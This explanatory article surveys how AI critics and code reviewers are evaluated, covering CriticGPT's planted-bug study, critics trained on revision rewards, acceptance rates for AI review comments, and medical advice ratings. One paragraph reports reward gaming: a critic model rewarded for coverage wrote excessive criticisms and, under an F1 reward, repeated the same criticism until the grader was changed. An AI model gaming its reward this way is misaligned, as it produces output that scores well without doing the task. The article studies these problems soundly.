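Saunders and colleagues showed that people found more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques, and OpenAI later tried the same idea on computer code with CriticGPT. But raters have to judge the critiques too, and a rater who overlooks a bug in a program may also fail to notice that a critique missed it. To address this, OpenAI planted bugs in the code so that raters would know at least one thing a good critique should mention.

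### How the CriticGPT study worked

McAleese and colleagues used ChatGPT's answers to programming requests, mostly short pieces of Python. Contractors from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training worked through each answer in four steps.

1. The contractor edits the code to plant a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
3. The contractor checks that a critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, and otherwise tries a trickier one. (The researchers did not strictly enforce this.)
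4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, with nothing to show which person or model wrote each one.

Contractors rated how concise each critique was, in addition to the ratings for the known bug, other missed problems, false alarms, nitpicks and overall quality. For the overall rating, they were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

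During training data collection, one of the four critiques was usually the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, so nobody rated their own work in the final evaluation.

CriticGPT's training followed the same steps as InstructGPT's, but started from a GPT-4 model and used the overall ratings of critiques. These preference ratings came from raters who knew about a bug that the critique should mention.

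For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write critiques, provided a second comparison.

### More bugs caught, and higher ratings

Preference and error detection agreed on planted bugs. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know the relevant programming library, and some bugs were hard to find. The researchers expect some people could still beat the models.

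The two measures agree partly because of the study's design. Raters saw a description of the planted bug and had to say whether each critique caught it, on the same form as the overall rating. A programmer who knew nothing about the bug might have rated the critiques differently.

The researchers also tested the critics on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. The win rates were lower on these bugs. The paper gives 69% intervals, which are converted to approximate 95% intervals in the table.

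| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |
| Contractor helped by CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 56–65% |

According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI reported the same percentage for CriticGPT against ChatGPT in its announcement. Both claims are correct because the two results round to the same number.

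The announcement also says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is the win rate in the last row, meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons. It doesn't measure error detection, so it doesn't mean that assisted reviewers caught more bugs in 60% of programs.

### The price of finding more bugs

Critiques that contained more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones. CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms and nitpicks than ChatGPT, but both raised more than contractors did.

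Training on ratings made the critic more cautious. On natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT with reinforcement learning alone raised fewer false alarms than ChatGPT but could miss severe problems more often. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to the trained critic making fewer claims and being trained with less computing power than ChatGPT. It had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget. But it had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which is a risk of training on errors that people invent.

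The researchers added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, to get longer critiques without many more false alarms. Each comment in a critique refers to a highlighted passage of the code, and the search forces the model to highlight more passages than it otherwise would.

1. The model starts a highlight and continues the critique in four different ways.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the search keeps the best two.
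3. The search makes the model add another highlighted passage to each of the two, again in four ways.
4. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, four from the first round and eight from each of the others. The search picks the one with the highest total:

`total = reward score + bonus × number of highlighted passages`

Suppose one critique has two highlighted passages and a reward score of 1.0, and another has five highlighted passages and a reward score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the second scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6.

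A developer can raise the bonus to catch more bugs or lower it to avoid false alarms, without retraining the critic. Across the four settings the researchers tried, CriticGPT averaged between two and five highlighted passages, and most of their results use the setting that averaged four. They don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. They considered it too expensive to find out, because they would have to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model for each setting.

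Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit, delete or add comments. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, with fewer false alarms than the search could achieve at that level of comprehensiveness. This is probably because the search has to choose between whole critiques, while a person can check each comment and delete only the wrong ones. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added new ones.

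Contractors assisted by CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but raters' preferences don't show this advantage. Raters preferred assisted contractors' critiques to unassisted contractors' 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted contractors' 62.8% of the time. The difference between these rates is well within chance.

A later paper, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), describes a model that was rewarded only for how many of the points in human critiques it covered. It learned to write far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results fell. When the researchers switched to an F1 score, which also counts precision, the model eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they had to tell the grader to check for repetition.

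### Why raters need a known error

Comparing two critiques of an answer is difficult when the answer has no known bug. A rater may have to check an obscure claim about a library they have never used, and also notice a serious problem that neither critique mentions. The rater can then end up choosing based on style. Many answers also have no serious problem, so comparing critiques of them does little to distinguish a good critic from a bad one.

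Contractors disagreed much less about which critique was better when the program had a planted bug and they could read a description of the bug than on ordinary code answers. The description may not account for the whole difference, because the programs also differed and the planted bugs were more severe, which may have made the choice easier. Showing contractors the same critiques with and without the description would isolate its effect.

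McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of unaltered code, and these were much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned less from these ratings because raters disagreed so often about unaltered code. They used GPT-4 to imitate human raters in this comparison, so the evidence is weaker than for the main results.

When raters know about a bug, a well-written critique that misses it is less likely to win, because they can see what it missed. Their ratings still depend on other qualities, so they can penalise a critique that catches the bug but buries it under ten trivial complaints. The same approach could work for summaries or advice if somebody can plant realistic errors in them.

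### Do critiques help people judge answers?

OpenAI wanted critiques mainly to help people give better ratings. To test this outside code, the researchers had CriticGPT critique a large number of ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to programming, that a rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem and that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave 6% of "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating.

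The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed a problem, and these were probably worse than average. The paper describes no such selection for the 6%. Contractors may also have accepted some complaints that were wrong or trivial. Still, CriticGPT evidently led people to many answers that a first rater had passed too easily.

In a harder experiment, the researchers used difficult competition problems and paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw critiques of both programs and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, and the researchers suspect that a single critique was too weak to find the bugs in the failed ones. They used an early version of the critic,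 without the search.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* studies a related set-up where a critic challenges an answer before a weaker judge decides whether to accept it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds barely changed the judge's accuracy. Debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. The post recommends checking beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which may not have been true of CriticGPT on the competition problems. It also recommends checking whether the judge verifies the critic's claims or just believes them. OpenAI acknowledges that its raters sometimes made mistakes after reading about bugs that CriticGPT had invented.

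The CriticGPT study did not test whether better critiques lead to a better final model. That would have meant training ChatGPT twice, once with ratings from people who had critiques and once with ratings from people who didn't, and comparing the code each version wrote. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve the ratings and so the model. They say this might not happen because a critic could lead all raters to make the same mistake, which may do more damage in training than scattered mistakes.

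The programs were also short, and each bug was in one place, whereas real bugs can span many files. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) moves towards longer work by training a small critic to advise a coding agent on strategy while the agent is still working.

### Scoring a critique by the revision it leads to

Since 2025, several research groups have trained critics without asking anyone to rate the critiques. They give the critique to a model, have it revise its answer, and check whether the new answer is better. If the task has tests or a known solution, this gives the critic a verifiable reward.

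Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for code. Their method, CTRL, first trains a critic to imitate critiques written with access to the test results. It then rewards the critic whenever the revised program passes all the tests. The table shows one round of revision on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, wrote the programs and was also the starting point for the CTRL critic. All figures are shares of all problems.

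| Critic | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Programs correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no extra training | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.4% |
| CTRL, after imitation only | 3.5% | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 2.1% | 10.7% |
| CTRL, after reinforcement learning | 4.7% | 0.9% | 11.8% |

GPT-4o's critiques fixed slightly more programs than those of the fully trained CTRL critic, but they also broke more than twice as many. A benchmark that counted only fixes would rank GPT-4o first. After the imitation stage of its training, the CTRL critic was better than before at telling correct programs from wrong ones, but its critiques broke nearly as many programs as they fixed.

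Xie and colleagues' critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger coding model, raising its share of correct CodeContests programs from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on another benchmark, GPT-4o improved more with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder. When Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the programs for that benchmark, 10.5% exceeded the time limit before revision and 16.6% did after revision with CTRL.

In *Critique-RL* (2025), Xi, Huang and colleagues identified a further problem with rewarding only the revision. When the first answer is right, the critic earns the reward by recommending no changes. Critics trained this way on school mathematics problems became too cautious. They protected right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. When the researchers gave full reward for correcting a wrong answer and only a fifth as much for preserving a right one, critics became too aggressive and spoiled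 more right answers. Under both reward schemes, the critics got better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other.

Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic was rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer was right, and in the second it was also rewarded for the revision. On a harder set of mathematics problems, a small model got 36.9% right without a critic, 46.1% with a critic trained by the CTRL method, and 48.6% with Xi and colleagues' critic. The CTRL critic's verdicts were correct 69% of the time, compared with 83% for Xi and colleagues' critic. *RefCritic* (2025) also rewards both the verdict and the revision, while *ReCrit* (2026) bases its reward on how correctness changes between the first answer and the second.

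### Preferred critiques and useful critiques

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) compared the two training signals directly. They trained one critic on a language model's choices between pairs of critiques, and another on how often the same model preferred the revised answers to the originals. The work covered conversation, summaries, factual questions, mathematics and code.

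People then compared critiques of 200 answers and, separately, the revisions those critiques led to. The table gives the win rates of the critic trained on revisions, counting each tie as half a win.

| Opponent | Win rate of its critiques | Win rate of the resulting revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same 8-billion-parameter model before training | 66% | 61% |
| The same model trained on preferred critiques | 54% | 60% |
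| A 70-billion-parameter model | 75% | 60% |

People's opinions of the critiques would have been a poor guide to their usefulness. They liked the critiques from the model trained on preferred critiques much better than the large model's, but the revisions from all three opponents did about equally well. On factual questions, people slightly preferred the critiques from the model trained on preferred critiques but the revisions from the model trained on revisions, though this comparison covered only 40 answers. According to Yu and colleagues, training on preferred critiques often produced thorough analysis with suggestions too vague to give the reviser much to act on.

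Since the reward here is a preference between answers, it can still favour surface features. A critique that tells the model to add headings and examples might earn a high reward without correcting any errors. Checking answers against tests or known solutions avoids this problem, but only works for tasks that have them.

### Did the critique cause the improvement?

A better revision doesn't prove that the critique was good, because a model may improve its answer without any help. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues measured this for creative and practical writing in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026). They had a small model revise the same first drafts with different kinds of feedback, and an automatic evaluator scored the writing. The first drafts averaged 72.3 points.

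| Feedback given to the model | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, just an instruction to revise | 1.0 |
| A generic critique | 1.0 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.6 |
| A critique of this draft, by the researchers' trained critic | 2.8 |

About a third of the trained critic's apparent benefit would thus have occurred without a critique. Any study that scores critiques by the revisions that follow them should include the first row as a baseline.

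In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced small critics with larger ones. A language model rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but the revisions were hardly better on average. The revisions improved more when they gave the same critique to a larger reviser. So how much a critique helps depends partly on the model that uses it, and a critic that suits one model may be less useful to another.

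The researchers trained their critic with a reward called TAIScore. A judge model uses the first draft, the critique and the revision to check whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. Critics trained only on the quality of the revision, or only on how good the critique looked, produced smaller gains of 2.1 and 1.9 points.

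Kim and colleagues also used critiques to train the writing model, which the CriticGPT study didn't do, although their setting was different. They trained the model to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts, then tested what it wrote without a critic. With revisions guided by the TAIScore critic, the model's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0. With the other two trained critics it reached 75.6 and 75.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on which reward was used to train the critic. These critiques guided a model's revisions, so the result doesn't show whether critiques would improve training by helping people give better ratings.

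A model can also ignore the critique and solve the problem from scratch. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built *RealCritic*, a benchmark that has a model criticise a solution and then correct it, and scores only whether the correction is right. They adjusted the instructions and added a check to catch models that started over, but the score still mixes skill at criticising with skill at solving problems, because the same model does both.

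Tang and colleagues had good reason to judge critiques by more than their verdicts. An earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good if it correctly identified the solution as right or wrong, but human readers judged almost a third of the critiques with correct verdicts to be poor. The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate model just to detect whether a program contained a planted bug. On the tenth of cases where that model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

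Scoring a critique by the revision it leads to can also hide false alarms. If the reviser ignores an invented bug, the critic's score doesn't drop, but a person reading the same critique may spend half an hour looking for the bug. An evaluation of a critic intended for human readers therefore still needs a separate count of false alarms, even if the critiques lead to excellent revisions.

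## Code review

Programmers on a shared project usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before anyone merges them into the main code. AI tools now write many of the review comments. Projects rarely ask developers which of two AI reviewers they prefer, but developers' responses to the comments are a rough substitute for a preference rating. Developers give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, act on some comments and dismiss others, and keep the tool or switch it off. Error detection here means finding real defects before the software is released. The acceptance rate, the share of comments that developers act on, is easy to collect and looks like a measure of error detection, since developers presumably act on comments that identify real defects.

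### What the acceptance rate leaves out

An AI reviewer's acceptance rate is the share of its comments that the pull request's author accepts. It leaves out defects the reviewer missed and counts every accepted comment equally, however serious the problem. Suppose a pull request contains a bug that will delete customers' data. One reviewer comments only on a misspelled variable name, which the author corrects, so its acceptance rate is 100%. Another reports the bug and makes two other complaints. The author accepts the bug report but dismisses the other two comments, so its acceptance rate is 33%.

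An accepted comment can also be wrong. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, quote a developer who said that some AI comments looked plausible but made no sense, and that people introduced new problems by changing their code to follow these comments.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measures usefulness and detection separately, using 174 bugs that open-source Python projects later fixed. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had AI tools review that pull request. Three language models then judged whether any comment identified the bug and what share of all the comments were useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78.0% of its comments were useful. The best tools found about a third of the bugs. Two of these, built on GPT-5.2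 and GPT-5-mini, found 33.0% and 33.7%, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for the GPT-5-mini tool.

The judges' idea of a useful comment may differ from a developer's. Each pull request also had only one known bug, so Gemini may have found others, which would have counted as useful comments but not as catches. Still, a team that looked only at usefulness would not know that the tool had missed more than nine in ten of the known bugs. A team could run a similar test on its own history by tracing each bug that reached users to the pull request that introduced it and checking whether the AI reviewer had mentioned it.

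The AI reviewers in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found at most 3.9% of the problems that people had raised in instruction files. Acceptance rate doesn't account for missed problems, so the reviewers would still have scored 100% on it if developers had accepted every comment they made.

### Why OpenAI gave up some recall

OpenAI's Codex reviewer, unlike CriticGPT, can search a whole code base and run code. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explained why they had accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. A reviewer protects nobody if developers switch it off, and they expect that a tool which is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed". (For checking code during training, OpenAI prefers the opposite balance.)

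The team wants the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

`value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm`

By fixing a defect now, the developer avoids later harm or work. But checking each comment takes effort whether or not the comment is right, so even a correct comment can have negative value. OpenAI gives the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth reading about. Developers can give the reviewer written instructions to report only the most certain and critical problems, or as many as it can find.

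Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These are good signs that developers find many of the comments useful. But reactions are optional, so they may not represent everyone who read a comment. OpenAI also says that Codex often helped developers make the changes. If an agent can apply a fix in seconds, a developer may accept a comment without deciding whether it matters.

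When Codex had written the whole pull request, 46% of the reviewer's comments led to a change, compared with 53% when a person had written it. Trębacz and colleagues take this as evidence that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's own code. These rates aren't enough to show this, because the reviewer could have missed far more bugs in Codex's code and still had the same percentage of its comments lead to changes.

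The evidence on detection is thinner. In the team's test, the reviewer found a large share of the problems that an earlier model had reported and people had confirmed, even with a small computing budget. This test leaves out any defect the earlier model missed and can't show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know, but it gives no figure or comparison with similar teams that lack the tool.

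### When a noisier reviewer is worth it

OpenAI's formula can also compare two reviewers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of pull requests contains 50 defects. Reviewer A finds 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms, while reviewer B finds 25 and raises 5. A developer spends 10 minutes checking each comment and loses another 15 minutes on each false alarm, perhaps by starting to change code that was fine. If each caught defect saves V minutes of later work, the two reviewers are worth, in minutes:

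`A: 40 × V − 100 × 10 − 60 × 15 = 40V − 1,900`

`B: 25 × V − 30 × 10 − 5 × 15 = 25V − 375`

A is worth more only if catching a defect saves more than about 102 minutes (15V > 1,525).

| Time saved per caught defect | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −12 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 8 hours | 19 hours |
| 2 hours | 48 hours | 44 hours |
| 8 hours | 288 hours | 194 hours |

If developers act on every correct comment and no others, A's acceptance rate is 40% and B's is 83%. These rates are the same in every row of the table, so B would rank higher on this measure even where a missed defect adds a full day's work.

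Under these assumptions, the formula also implies that a single comment is worth making if its chance of being right is above 25 / (V + 15). That threshold is 33% when catching a defect saves an hour, 19% when it saves two hours and 5% when it saves eight. A makes 70 more comments than B and catches 15 more defects, so about 21% of the extra comments catch a defect. That is enough to justify them if each catch saves two hours, but not if it saves one.

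Using one average saving for every defect hides how much the savings vary. A's extra catches are not worth 25 hours of developers' time if they are all misleading variable names, but they probably are if one of them would have taken the service offline for a day.

The calculation also assumes that developers read every comment, but OpenAI doubts they would do so with a noisy reviewer. Suppose they read a random 80% of A's comments and all of B's. For A to be the better choice, each defect they see must then save more than about 164 minutes, up from 102. If they read only 60% of A's comments, they see 24 of the defects A found, compared with 25 for B, and no saving per defect would make A the better choice.

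### What developers do with AI comments

Developers are less receptive to AI comments in open-source projects that use CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 of its comments and the developers' replies. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments by changing the code or opening a ticket to deal with the problem later. They rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion among colleagues.

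But CodeRabbit had made 332,693 comments in these projects, and the researchers excluded the 91% that received no reply. A developer may not reply because they agreed and fixed the code, or because they thought the comment was nonsense and ignored it. The true acceptance rate would be 94% if developers accepted every unanswered comment and 3% if they accepted none of them. The true rate is surely well inside that range, but we can't tell where from the study's data.

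The labels may also exaggerate rejection. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, and its instructions were to label a reply as a rejection unless the developer clearly accepted the comment or called in a colleague. Unclear answers therefore counted against CodeRabbit. In a sample of 297, the model's labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' (kappa of 0.74).

In 42% of the cases where developers rejected a review comment, the suggestion was valid but didn't fit what the developer wanted. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the code was only a prototype. The other 58% of rejected suggestions were mistaken, redundant or outside the scope of the change. Of all the comments with replies, developers rejected 56%, treated 33% as invalid, and said that 24% described a problem that didn't exist. Counting every rejection as a false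 alarm would therefore more than double the false-alarm share, from 24% to 56%.

Developers can also accept two kinds of comments at similar rates even when one kind is more accurate. They rejected 56.2% of comments about whether the code works and 56.7% of comments about how easy it will be to maintain, but they called 35.1% of the comments about function invalid, compared with 25.1% of those about maintenance. The maintenance comments were right more often, but developers more often had other reasons to leave the code unchanged.

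Lin and colleagues suggest training a small model to predict which comments developers will reject, so that the tool can hold them back. In a test, their best model caught 87% of the rejected comments, but developers had not rejected about a third of the comments it flagged. Such a filter would also hold back valid comments that developers merely dislike, which would raise the acceptance rate but might mean developers hear about fewer real problems.

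CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. The share of rejections made because the suggestion was invalid fell over the same period, so at least some of the increase probably came from better comments.

### Comparing acceptance rates

Studies differ in what they count as acceptance. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects, and counted a comment as resolved when somebody marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. Anyone doing so only has to click once and doesn't have to change the code. Developers also forget to mark comments as resolved. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments that had received replies, developers had accepted 114.

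*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) argues that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem are three different outcomes. It cites a deployment at the company Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments.

| Reviewer | What counted as acceptance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, at OpenAI | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
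| CodeRabbit | The author's reply showed that they would act (comments with replies only) | 36.4% |
| Copilot | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, in open-source projects | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
| Automated reviewer at Beko | Developers resolved the comment | 73.8% |

Even the three rates from Cynthia and colleagues, which share a definition, cover different kinds of comment, so they don't show that Copilot is twice as good as CodeRabbit. Of Codex's resolved comments, 89% were about functional defects, compared with only 18% of Copilot's, which more often suggested a different approach or better documentation. Across the three tools, developers acted on about 67% of comments about functional problems and 74% of those about maintenance. This 7-point difference can explain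 some of Codex's lower rate, but it is too small to account for the 18-point gap between Codex and Copilot. The researchers suggest that developers' familiarity with each tool and how it fits into their work may also matter.

Developers acted on simple comments most often. They acted on 84% of the 653 comments that had no explanation, and most of those concerned surface matters such as documentation, layout and names. A developer can see at a glance that a name is misspelled, but may need an hour to check a claim that two processes might overwrite each other's data. Designing a tool to raise its acceptance rate can therefore favor small, obvious points.

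*CodeReviewBench* (2026) uses a stricter rule. Its judge model counts a comment as acted on only if a later code change clearly responds to it, not if the change is merely nearby. The benchmark separately compares the tool's suggestions with the problems that developers fixed after the review. This comparison also shows which of those problems the tool never mentioned, but it can't identify problems that everyone missed.

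### What developers complain about

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in the summer of 2026. The most common complaint about AI comments was that they missed important issues, which 54% of those who answered said happened at least half the time. Comments that were too long or complicated were reported that often by 53%, nitpicks by 42% and inaccurate comments by 35%.

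Yet 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it had made them worse. People can reasonably be pleased with a tool that misses a lot if they also review the code themselves and the tool catches a few extra problems. The danger is that they stop looking for problems themselves. 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been too shallow because they had relied on AI. OpenAI is similarly concerned that teams may treat a Codex review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

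The developers' complaint about missed issues is better evidence about detection than their satisfaction is, but it covers only the misses that somebody later noticed.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's view that people abandon noisy tools. One interviewee said that colleagues ignore a review bot because its first versions were so noisy. Another let a bot post comments on its own until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and sifts the results. In the survey, 11% reported scaling back AI review after negative feedback, and 45% said that authors didn't engage with AI comments at least half the time. However, the company's developers used many different tools, so the survey can't show how precise a tool must be for people to keep reading its comments.

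### Finding a defect and approving the code anyway

Some AI reviewers also pass or fail the change, and a team can let that verdict decide whether the code may be merged. Shen and colleagues tested such verdicts in November 2026. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 changes, which AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by the corrected labels. The reviewers could read the whole code base and run their own tests. Each model worked at three effort settings, which control how much it thinks and checks before answering.

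Across the nine combinations, the reviewers passed between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes. Other language models then read the reviews and looked for the known defect.

| Reviews of wrong changes | Named the defect | Named part of it | Did not name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer failed the change (205) | 146 | 23 | 36 |
| Reviewer passed the change (290) | 111 | 64 | 115 |

The reviewers failed 41% of the wrong changes and named the defect in 52% of the reviews, but only 29% of the reviews did both. A team that merges code automatically after a "pass" gets no benefit from the 111 reviews that described the defect but passed the change. A developer who reads the comments could still benefit, although a "pass" at the top gives them little reason to read on.

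The reviewers may have seen these defects and judged them unimportant. They were told to fail a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. A language model that checked the original problem reports found that 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed tests of behavior that the report may never have asked for. It found only six changes where the report clearly required the behavior, and at medium or high effort Claude Opus 5.5 passed one of those six changes. These judgements are tentative because a single model made them after the results were in. If they are right, many of the apparent misses are disagreements about what the change was supposed to do.

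At high effort, Opus passed 25 of the wrong changes, down from 37 at low effort. It wrongly failed 2 of the 35 correct changes at both settings, so it hadn't simply become quicker to object, as reviewer A is in the break-even example. Without the 32 disputed changes, however, the improvement was no longer clear.

### Explanations and fixes

An AI reviewer can become more useful to a developer without catching more bugs. Farrag had six models review short Python and Java programs, either giving only a verdict or also explaining the problem and proposing a fix. The models wrongly accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also explained and fixed. They missed so few bugs with a verdict alone that there was little room for improvement.

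The explanations gave developers something to check. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted bug, as judged by language models. The models' fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the two most demanding sets of tests. But asking for an explanation and a fix also raised the share of correct programs that the models rejected from 3.7% to 5.9%. Farrag calculates the effect on 100 programs, 10 of which have bugs.

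| Per 100 programs | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Explanations that locate the bug | – | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the tests | – | 9.2 |

OpenAI's formula, with the figures from the earlier example, suggests that developers given only verdicts would spend about 182 minutes per 100 programs on checking and false alarms. With explanations, they would face two more false alarms, so they would save time overall only if the time to check each rejection fell from 10 minutes to below 7. That seems plausible when the explanation points to the faulty line, but Farrag did not time anyone. A good fix would save more time.

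Explanations and fixes could also change how developers respond to review comments. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change and 64.6% of those that didn't. The comments may have differed in other ways, but if including a fix makes acceptance more likely, a tool could raise its acceptance rate by attaching fixes without finding more bugs.

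Farrag ran 121 fixes that the models had proposed for programs with no known defect, and 29% failed the tests or didn't run. A developer who applied one of the failing fixes without testing it would have broken working code while raising the acceptance rate.

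## Medical advice

Patients, clinicians who say which answer they prefer, and clinicians who score each answer for accuracy and harm can disagree about the same medical advice. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a baby's fever, and the reply gives kind, clear and correct advice about fluids and medicine but doesn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. The parent may be very happy with this reply. A doctor comparing it with another reply may prefer it for its clarity, while a doctor scoring it for harm is more likely to ask what is missing. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), in which 15 physicians assessed chatbots' answers, gives this omission as an example of missing information.

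Researchers sometimes ask physicians and lay people different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians rated AI answers to 30 online forum questions on accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated how trustworthy the same answers seemed, and how easy they were to understand and act on. Each group rated qualities it was equipped to judge, but the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

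### What patients and the public prefer

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people can tell accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. The study was published in NEJM AI in 2025, but GPT-3 dates from 2020. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these judgments, the researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy.

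In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

The study had 300 participants in three experiments, but the main comparison comes from 96 of them, who rated answers without knowing who had written them.

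| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Clarity may partly explain this, since participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors'. Length doesn't explain it, because all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words.

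The study is weaker evidence that people trust wrong answers than its title suggests. An answer could count as low-accuracy if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians who judged the AI's answers also knew they came from an AI. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when six other physicians rated the AI's and doctors' answers without knowing the source, but physicians who knew the source scored the AI's answers much lower. So some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been as good as the doctors' answers that lay people rated about the same.

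Lay people can also prefer worse advice for reasons other than style. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of nearly identical chatbot conversations. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, but one recommended treatment from clinical guidelines and the other recommended what local doctors often give. For example, the second chatbot prescribed antibiotics for a common cold, although they don't work against viruses. For a toddler with viral diarrhoea, it prescribed a medicine that guidelines advise against at that age.

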